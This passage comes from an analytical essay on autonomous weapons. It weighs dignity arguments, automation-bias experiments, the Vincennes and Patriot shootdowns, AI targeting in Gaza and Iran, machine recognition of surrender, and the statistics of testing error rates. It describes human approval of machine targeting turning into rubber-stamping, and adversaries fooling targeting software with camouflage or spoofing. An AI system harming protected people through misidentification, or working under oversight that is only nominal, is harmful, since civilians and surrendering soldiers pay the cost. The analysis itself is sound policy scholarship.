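| A drone finds and destroys a crewed tank | Yes | Probably not, since the profile describes a tank |
| Software recommends a person, and an officer studies the case and orders the strike | No | Partly, since software picked the person out |
| Software recommends people, and an officer approves one every 45 seconds | Probably | Yes |
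| A ship's gun shoots down a missile with nobody aboard | No | No |

The version about understanding covers tank crews because they die just as riflemen do, and nobody considered them either. Heyns goes further and includes bystanders, whom he thinks the machine reduces to objects even more clearly than it does its targets. His example of mercy involved a crewed bomber, which a ban on targeting people would still let a machine shoot down. A supporter who wants to protect only the people whom the target profile describes has to rely on the version about data.

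But that version also covers some strikes that a person orders. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* considers targeting support software as well as autonomous weapons, and the data version seems to offer no reason to exempt it. The table's figure of 45 seconds per target comes from a report, quoted by Schwarz and Renic, that users of the US military's Project Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour. At that rate, an officer may be legally responsible for every strike without having thought about any of the people targeted.

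The dignity argument therefore supports the ban on targeting people, though the version about understanding implies that the ban is too narrow. The argument supports the human approval rule only where someone is likely to die, and only in the strong form that gives the approver time to think. In those cases it also rules out replacing a human decision with a performance standard, because no test measures the wrong at issue.

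Heyns settled on meaningful human control. He suggests this could be enough even if people only program the machine and have a real chance to override it. This fits badly with his comparison to the mandatory death penalty, because a programmer also decides in advance and a supervisor may never consider the particular victim.

### What each answer costs

Suppose soldiers taking a town would wrongly kill ten civilians, and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill four. Someone who forbids the weapons on grounds of dignity must accept six more civilian deaths. They must believe that being selected as a target by a machine wrongs an enemy fighter, even though the army may lawfully kill him, and that this wrong is serious enough to justify letting the six civilians die.

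Heyns accepts that more people could die under a prohibition. He compares such a prohibition with the bans on torture and on some kinds of mass surveillance, which human rights lawyers defend even when breaking them would save lives. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board.

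The comparisons show that a right can sometimes outweigh a number of lives, but not that the right not to be killed by a machine does. Torture is forbidden whoever the victim is, whereas the law already allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters. The German case is even less helpful, because the court objected to the state killing innocent passengers even though a human minister would have made the decision on the day.

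Many critics of autonomous weapons hold a less absolute view. Heller quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who have their own moral objection to the weapons but say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" it. On that view, saving enough lives can outweigh dignity, and someone who holds it should be able to say roughly how many. They could consistently reject a weapon that saved six people and accept one that saved thousands.

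Those who reject the dignity argument have to accept that if an army killed thousands of sleeping conscripts in one night without anyone thinking about any of them individually, their deaths would be no worse than if someone had considered each one, provided that every target was lawful. Heller goes further and argues that if machines spared more civilians, the law would require states to use them instead of soldiers.

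They should also be able to explain why a court may not let an accurate machine pass death sentences, a practice Heyns thinks even the most authoritarian government would find unthinkable. A good answer is that a trial decides what one person deserves, so the defendant is owed a hearing, while a soldier who shoots a sleeping enemy isn't judging what that enemy deserves. This answer works only for someone who is comfortable with armies killing people as members of a group. Even then, it doesn't address Russell's fear of mass killing or the worry that these weapons make wars easier to start, since neither depends on what a machine can understand.

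## How well people perform when they must approve a machine's choice

The dignity argument requires that a person make the decision, whether or not they do so accurately. Supporters of the human approval rule also expect it to reduce mistakes, which it will do only if the approver notices when the machine has picked the wrong target.

The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. Approving a strike on a timber lorry because software has labelled it a rocket launcher is an error of commission, while missing a real rocket launcher because the software raised no alarm is an error of omission. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

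Time pressure makes automation bias worse. Cummings notes in Technology and Society that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and that people stop weighing all the relevant information when rushed. Frequent alerts also weaken human oversight. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often halted with an obscure error message and waited for the operator to press "P" to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators pressed the key dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

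An approver also needs information that the machine did not supply. Someone who sees only the software's label and the image it was based on will probably be fooled by whatever fooled the software. The danger of delay also encourages approval, because an officer who rejects a real missile may lose the ship within a minute but may never find out about approving a false target.

Making machines more accurate doesn't stop people from relying on them too much, and may make the problem worse, because people look less for mistakes that are rare. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera concluded that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

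### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air defence system. It was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used.

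The ship's radar showed the aircraft climbing, and its equipment picked up the transponder code of a civilian flight. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), explains how the crew nevertheless came to believe that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator also received a military code, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airliner was 27 minutes late and the two airports were in different time zones. The captain, William Rogers, then asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The computer had reassigned that number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and the answer Rogers received described that jet.

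Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts them. In an endorsement attached to it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, confirmed that the sensor data were accurate, but added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew therefore misread accurate data rather than overruling a correct identification. The design of Aegis contributed to the mistake, because the system reused the track number and its large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended looking into adding this information to the display.

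Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, because it reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and the aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute without answering warnings. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and revised rules told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. But Crowe was defending his own service, and some officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness.

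Some commanders nearby had judged the aircraft correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides, saw it climbing steadily. He pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, and got no response. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information than he had. His assumption is closer to automation bias than anything Rogers did.

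People already made every decision, so requiring a person's approval would not have saved the airliner. The case shows that a person with the final say can make a fatal error even when the right data are available.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The opposite failure happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot air defence system misclassified two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, as enemy missiles. Patriot crews shot both down, killing three airmen.

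Patriot can run in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, or a semi-automatic mode, in which it picks out threats and a person must engage them. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in at least one of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. That crew was complying with the human approval rule.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot, because a crew has very little time once the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills, with little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures that included unsuitable displays and software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist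 who worked on Patriot for 35 years, thought the crews were the most important factor. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Two of Patriot's 11 launches in that war hit allied aircraft. This is a terrible record, but it doesn't show how often crews caught the system's mistakes, because crews don't fire at targets they reject. To calculate that rate, the Army would need to count the false targets that crews refused.

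The Navy used Aegis quite differently, although Aegis has much the same modes. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, and their training warns them that parts of the system fail. Yet a 1991 Navy manual also instructed them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the correct identification signal. A rule that requires approval does not settle whether to fire or hold fire when in doubt, and two equally careful approvers will make very different mistakes if their orders differ on this.

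### Experiments with wrong advice

Accidents show what can go wrong but not how often, so researchers have deliberately given people wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI therefore seems to make people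 trust its advice more than they would with the least background.

These rates measure influence, not error, since changing an answer was often correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to welcome advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI was wrong in easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12) and the civilians 18.2 per cent (15 to 21). These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly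 twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, as sensible approvers should.

Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, because West Point selects its students and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably doesn't mean that they ignored nearly half of the good advice they got, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a correct first answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). For the same reason, the figures of 8 and 18 per cent may understate how often people gave in when wrong advice contradicted them.

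Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got much more dramatic results from a simulated drone strike. Participants saw a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and they chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

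| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Making the robot less human barely reduced how often people deferred to it. Online participants changed their answer 68 per cent of the time when a humanoid with facial expressions disagreed with them, and 65 per cent of the time when the disagreement came from a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and people who felt sure of their first answer were more likely to keep it.

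The robot told participants it could make mistakes, but they never learned how often it did. Online participants rated its ability at the task well above their own. People should usually defer to an adviser they believe is more accurate, so these participants' error was to believe this without evidence. Soldiers who approve targets for a well-tested weapon would have some evidence, so the experiment is a better guide to what happens when a weapon is untested or no longer works as well as it did in its tests.

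Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice, 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The choice had no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure automation bias, but it gives some reason to doubt that an approver's moral judgement will stay independent of the machine's recommendations.

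### What a laboratory cannot show

Participants are in no danger, and their mistakes don't kill anyone. Fear might make a real approver check more carefully, or accept whatever answer the machine provides. A 12-minute survey also can't reproduce the fatigue of the tenth hour of a night shift, or pressure from a commander who wants to know why the last strike took so long.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of those that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that did find it under such conditions had much weaker evidence. On this view, the drone experiment probably exaggerates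 how easily a trained officer would defer to the machine.

Other features of these experiments make people look better than they would be in practice. In both the aircraft and drone tasks, participants had to commit to an answer before they got any advice. An approver whose screen already shows a red box around a vehicle has no earlier answer to stick to. The advice in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time. A weapon that armies would buy might be wrong about one target in a hundred, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people would then check less.

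An early recommendation from a machine can lead people to make mistakes they would avoid on their own. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by whether dark or light cells predominated. On the images for which the AI gave wrong recommendations, people without assistance made errors 4 per cent of the time, while two groups with AI assistance made errors 32 and 35 per cent of the time.

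The obvious remedy is to make approvers decide before they see the machine's choice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces reliance on wrong advice. An approver could practically do this when judging a parked truck, but searching a whole valley for targets independently would remove most of the software's benefit.

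Even if people catch some errors, a person and a machine together may do worse than the machine alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Most of these studies were not about weapons, and the combination may have done better on some tasks. But supporters of the approval rule can't assume that requiring a person's approval improves decisions.

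### Gaza and Iran

Armies already run large systems in which software proposes targets and people approve them. Because people approve the targets, these systems satisfy the human approval rule, at least in its weak form. Very little reliable information exists about how well the approvers perform.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Israel has used two such systems, Lavender and Gospel, to generate target recommendations in Gaza. There is dispute over how carefully officers reviewed Lavender's recommendations. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the reviews were very short. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which cites Abraham and Human Rights Watch, describes officers approving outputs in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Abraham reported that officers were confirming that the target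 was male.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

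The allegation of 20-second reviews therefore remains unproven, as does the claim that every target was properly examined. Records of how long each review took and how many recommendations officers rejected could settle much of the dispute. If the later account is right, longer reviews might not have helped much. An officer could spend an hour on a file and still approve a doubtful target because a commander had set the required level of confidence too low.

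The evidence from the US war against Iran in 2026 is mostly about speed. According to press reports cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Senior commanders got information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. According to Davidovic, the US military also used language models in the war.

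These accounts don't establish that American officers approved targets carelessly, and they don't include how many recommendations the officers rejected or how many of the strikes they approved were mistakes. But before the war, an Army corps with 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 people were presumably not checking one another's work, but some would have had a chance to notice a mistake, and a team one-hundredth the size has far fewer such chances.

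### What an approver catches, and what it costs

Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and the approver rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The approver then stops three wrong attacks, lets seven through, and blocks 4.5 of the 90 right ones. Approval prevents some harm, but much less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

The table shows how the result might change. Apart from the training row, the figures are invented.

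| Conditions | Wrong targets caught | Right targets lost | Wrong attacks (of 10) | Right attacks lost (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Rushed approver who sees only the machine's picture | 30% | 5% | 7 | 4.5 |
| Same approver, better trained | 68% | 5% | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Same approver, more time | 50% | 12% | 5 | 10.8 |
| Same approver, plus an independent sensor | 80% | 5% | 2 | 4.5 |

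The training row assumes that training reduces missed errors by as much as the gap between the civilians (18.2 per cent) and the West Point cadets (8.3 per cent). This is optimistic, since training may not explain the whole gap. More time helps the approver spot mistakes, but some real targets drive away or fire first during the delay, so the row for more time counts them as lost.

An independent sensor could help most because it might not make the same mistake as the machine. If software mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher because of its shape, a second photograph from the same angle adds little, but a heat sensor or a soldier with a view of the road might expose the error. The approver still needs to look at this evidence and be free to act on it. The crew of the Vincennes told the captain that the aircraft was descending while the radar still showed it climbing.

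Whether approval is worthwhile also depends on how accurate the machine is. In the rushed case, approval loses 1.5 right attacks for every wrong one it prevents. Most people would accept that if the wrong targets were families in trucks. Now suppose the machine improves until only one target in 100 is wrong, and the approver performs exactly as before. For every 100 targets, approval then prevents 0.3 wrong attacks and loses 4.95 right ones, or 16.5 for every wrong attack prevented. In practice, the approver would probably do worse, having grown used to a machine that is nearly always right. This is the strongest argument for lifting the approval requirement once a weapon has proved reliable at a particular task, although someone who thinks one wrongful killing is worse than 17 missed targets could still support keeping it.

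The number of targets can matter more than the approver's skill. At the rate of 80 an hour reported for Maven, one officer would review 640 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If 64 were wrong and the officer caught 30 per cent of them, about 45 wrong attacks would go ahead. An officer who spent ten minutes on each proposal would review only 48, of which about five would be wrong, so even missing all five would lead to far fewer wrong attacks. But the slower officer would also approve at most 43 correct proposals, while the faster one would approve about 547, which is why armies at war resist slowing down.

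Armies could improve these numbers without waiting for a treaty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting workloads so that people have time to think, requiring them to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine, and auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. A government that relies on human approval as its main safeguard should also be able to report how many false targets its officers catch, which its army could measure by mixing known false targets into exercises.

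## How well machines identify people who may lawfully be attacked, and whether tests can show it

Exercises that include known false targets would also show how often the machine proposes a wrong target. A performance standard depends on that rate more than the other two rules do.

To identify a lawful human target, a weapon has to detect a person, recognise that the person is a combatant, and recognise whether the combatant has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Each task is harder than the one before. Software that is excellent at detecting people can still be very bad at recognising surrender, so a commander would learn very little from a single accuracy figure for "recognising people".

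### From a warm shape to a soldier

Machines are already good at detecting people. Heat cameras pick out a body against cold ground, and many ordinary cars brake for pedestrians. But most of this public experience is civilian, and pedestrians don't try to hide under camouflage as soldiers may. The larger problem is that detecting people doesn't distinguish those who may lawfully be attacked, such as a sniper, from those who may not, such as a shepherd.

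Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggested a crude way for a weapon to identify combatants. It would treat any body-sized heat signature as an enemy soldier if it was within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A farmer with a shotgun would also fit this profile. So would a soldier who had just dropped his rifle at his feet and raised his hands, because the rifle would still be within half a metre.

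Uniforms are a better clue in a war between regular armies. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (December 2025) that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. The article supports this claim with a think-tank report from 2016 and a law article from 2020, and it gives no error rate measured in combat. Recognising a uniform would also not be enough to identify a lawful target, because army medics and chaplains wear uniforms too and the law protects them.

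Where fighters wear no uniform, Wood would have the weapon hold its fire until someone points or uses a gun. This would spare most civilians. It would also spare lookouts and people who phone in targets for mortars, and Wood accepts this even though the law allows soldiers to attack some of them.

Even then, the weapon must recognise a gun. Wood imagines sending a drone into an enemy command post that is very reliable at recognising uniforms but only moderately reliable at recognising weapons. He supposes it would shoot three to five civilians there after mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood defends using the drone because the alternative is a bomb that would kill everyone in the building. The drone compares more favourably with that bomb than it would with a careful soldier.

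Some newer tests assess which targets a model chooses rather than how well it identifies people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares the targets that language models choose with the rules of humanitarian law and with American limits on civilian casualties. Such a test is useful for software that advises officers, but a model that knows every rule about civilians could still misidentify what a man in a picture is holding.

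### Raised hands, white flags and wounds

Sparrow writes mainly about surrender, which he thought robots would struggle to recognise for perhaps several decades. Part of his argument is that a robot must be able to detect, for example, that soldiers have left cover, dropped their weapons and put up their hands. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that moving machines could not yet recognise objects reliably across different surroundings and lighting. Vision software has improved enormously since then, and programs that track the position of people's limbs are now common, so this part of the argument is much weaker than it was.

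The argument about context has held up better. Signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, but Sparrow argues that they all express the same intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's power. They also intend the enemy to see this, and the signal to be so clear that missing it would be unreasonable.

Soldiers can also fake these intentions. If a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it flew over and pick up their rifles once it had gone. But a weapon that discounted the gesture would kill people who meant it. The weapon also can't take prisoners, which makes this worse. Soldiers who surrender to a drone with no troops nearby may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time, and an army that kept facing them again could come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

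Defenders of the weapons reply that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier has to make that intention clear and the attacker doesn't have to guess it. Trabucco and Heller conclude that a weapon need only recognise certain actions, such as raising a white flag or throwing up one's hands, and that machines will eventually manage this if they can't already. Wood says that some already do. He cites two 2015 reports on South Korean sentry guns that were supposedly built to demand surrender and recognise several signs of it, but the claim comes with no count of how often this worked.

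The reply is convincing for a soldier who stands still in the open with empty hands. The ICRC offers a harder case, in which one soldier lays down a weapon to surrender and another moves to shoulder his and fire. The two movements could look alike to a sensor. A few more seconds of video would usually separate them, and a machine can risk waiting, as Arkin argued. A weapon that broke off whenever it was unsure would rarely kill someone who was surrendering, but an army using it would have to accept that enemies would exploit its caution by faking surrender. That is more a reason for armies not to want such a weapon than an obstacle to building a lawful one.

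Wounded soldiers may not signal that they are out of the fight. According to the ICRC, they may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards enemy lines to get help. Wood points out that the law protects those whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, which depends on what the attacker can see or hear. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams that the pilot of a fast jet can't. Wood describes the law fairly, but his reasoning implies that small drones should meet a demanding standard, because a drone hovering five metres from a man in a crater may have a better view of him than any infantryman. He accepts that any autonomous weapon arguably needs at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless its users make this unnecessary, for example by using it for a single strike that cannot finish off those it has wounded.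 Neither Wood nor his critics offer a measured error rate for recognising wounds.

How much a weapon's ability to detect surrender matters depends partly on how long it searches. Sparrow likens a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo, which may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders during the run and the torpedo still sinks it, Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, because a person checked the ship at launch. A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area and attacks targets that nobody has checked, so the machine has to detect surrender itself.

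To make surrender easier to detect, Sparrow also considers having every unit carry an electronic beacon that broadcasts its surrender on an agreed frequency. This might work for ships, aircraft and tanks, but few militias could equip every fighter with one. The weapon would still have to recognise raised hands unless countries agreed that only the beacon counted. Under that agreement, a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine.

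### Surrendering to robots in Ukraine

Soldiers have already surrendered to machines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian troops in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reported this as the first surrender of its kind. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, a robot was approaching a wrecked dugout when the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian troops saw the message through a drone, and drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines.

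The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave a different account of what seems to be the same operation. In its version, the robot broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. Although the operation was on camera throughout, the two accounts differ on how many people surrendered and how they signalled it.

Other surrenders are planned in advance. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme lets Russian soldiers arrange one by text message, wait for a drone and follow it out. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* describes videos that show them how. Russia reports similar cases. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен*, a June 2026 story by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, says that a drone led a trapped Ukrainian soldier into captivity.

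The largest claim came that autumn, when Ukraine said an operation involving armed ground robots had led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. In *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) write that CNN could not verify the claim. The video of the prisoners shows human guards. They report that Ukrainian forces dropped some of the robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from command centres in Ukrainian territory.

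These cases show that a soldier can surrender to a machine when someone is watching through its camera, but not that software can recognise surrender. People read the cardboard sign, decided that it was genuine and held their fire. Software can now read handwriting, but a designer who had listed white flags and raised hands as signs of surrender might not have thought of cardboard. The reports also can't provide a success rate, because armies publicise the surrenders that worked, and people killed by a drone despite raising their hands are unlikely to appear in either side's videos.

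### What a hit rate measures

Drones in Ukraine automate some parts of an attack much more often than others. Software can help a drone navigate when the enemy jams its signals, and terminal guidance can keep it on a target that a pilot has already marked. A drone would be an autonomous weapon if its software chose the target.

There is little evidence of this last step. Trabucco and Heller wrote in 2022 that Russia's Lancet drone could circle an area and then strike a preselected target on its own, and that Ukraine's Punisher could target autonomously with help from a smaller scout drone. Both armies normally had a person supervising, and it was unclear whether either had ever attacked without one. Four years later, according to Larson, experts still had no confirmed case of such an attack on people. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026)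 reports that the vast majority of robots on both sides are remote-controlled.

A robot assault without soldiers at the front may still have an operator controlling every robot, though reports of such assaults can suggest otherwise. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026), for example, describes an attack that Russian drones defeated.

The best-known performance figures measure guidance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An improvement of about that size is plausible, because jamming often cuts a drone's link to its operator in the last seconds of a flight. But these are broad estimates rather than results from a controlled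 trial, and the manufacturers and drone units that know most about hit rates have reasons to want them to look high.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure how many attacks were lawful. A hit means that the drone reached what the pilot had marked. Hitting a family's car counts as a success if the pilot marked it, and so does hitting a soldier who raised his hands after the drone locked on.

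Suppose pilots mark a protected person or object as the target in 5 per cent of attacks. Of 100 drones launched without terminal guidance, 15 hit something, and an average of 0.75 hits are wrongful. With guidance, 75 hit something and 3.75 hits are wrongful. Guidance raises the hit rate fivefold, but the share of hits that are wrongful stays at 5 per cent. The number of protected people killed then depends on how many drones the army launches.

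### How 99 per cent accuracy can mean half the targets are wrong

For a weapon that chooses people by itself, the danger also depends on what share of the people in the area are lawful targets. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 might be lawful targets and the other 9,900 protected from attack. If the weapon's software classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly, it flags 99 of the lawful targets, but it also flags 1 per cent of the protected people, which is another 99. Half of the people it flags are therefore protected.

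The same software does far better in places with more fighters and fewer civilians:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who are protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 9,900 | 9,801 | 1 | 0.01% |

A weapon's test score therefore can't show by itself whether the weapon is safe to use. Someone must also estimate how many protected people are nearby, and armies can get this wrong because civilians sometimes stay at the front long after others assume they have left. In the spring of 2026, a Ukrainian robot rescued a 77-year-old woman who was trying to leave the ruined front-line town of Lyman by road. An autonomous gun set to fire at anyone on that road could have shot her.

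Half the people the software flags in the town are protected. To cut that share to 1 per cent while still finding 99 of the 100 targets, the software could wrongly flag only one of the 9,900 protected people. Its error rate for protected people would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

If the mistakes were independent, requiring two matches would cut the false flags from 99 to about one and still find 98 of the 100 targets. But if a rake looks like a rifle from above, it will probably look like one again ten seconds later. A weapon that needs only one match could make a new mistake each time it scans someone. If the mistakes were independent, a farmer it scanned 69 times would have about an even chance of being flagged at least once.

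Overall accuracy can also hide a weapon's failure to recognise soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, because they are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 enemy soldiers are in this group. A weapon that attacked all 1,000 would be right about 98 per cent of them. Testers therefore have to report results for surrendering and wounded soldiers separately.

### Three thousand trials without a mistake

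Showing that a weapon makes very few mistakes takes a large number of tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials with no errors, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

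| Trials with no error | Highest error rate the result leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 4 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A weapon that gets a quarter of cases wrong could thus complete ten demonstrations without an error. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. Showing a rate low enough for the town in the earlier example would take about 30,000 trials.

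Testers need far fewer trials to reject a bad weapon than to approve a good one. If a weapon attacked three surrendering soldiers in its first 300 trials, testers could be almost certain that its error rate was above 1 in 1,000, and could stop testing.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 actors each surrender 100 times in the same field, testers have 3,000 recordings but may learn little more than they would from one recording of each actor. If the software fails to recognise one actor's raised hands against his white snowsuit, it will probably fail on most of his other recordings. Testing fifty drones that run the same program does not provide fifty independent tests either. The ICRC also warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that emerge only from the group.

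Each set of conditions may also need its own trials. Four kinds of terrain, by day and by night, in summer and in winter, make 16 combinations. At 3,000 trials each, testing them all would take 48,000 staged surrenders, not counting tests of whether the machine recognizes wounded people.

### Why the test range may not resemble the war

A bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to situations like those in the trials, and new situations keep arising in war. Software tested on dry farmland may perform worse in a burning town. Testers can add burning towns to the next set of trials, but only if they think to include them.

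An average over random trials is a poor guide to how a weapon will perform when an enemy chooses the conditions. Simpson and Müller predicted that the enemy would search for camouflage that works. Suppose that one pattern in 1,000 hides soldiers from the software. Testers who pick patterns at random will seldom find it, but once the enemy does, every soldier may wear it. The same applies to tricks that make a weapon attack the wrong people, such as painting a military marking on a school bus. The ICRC concludes that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

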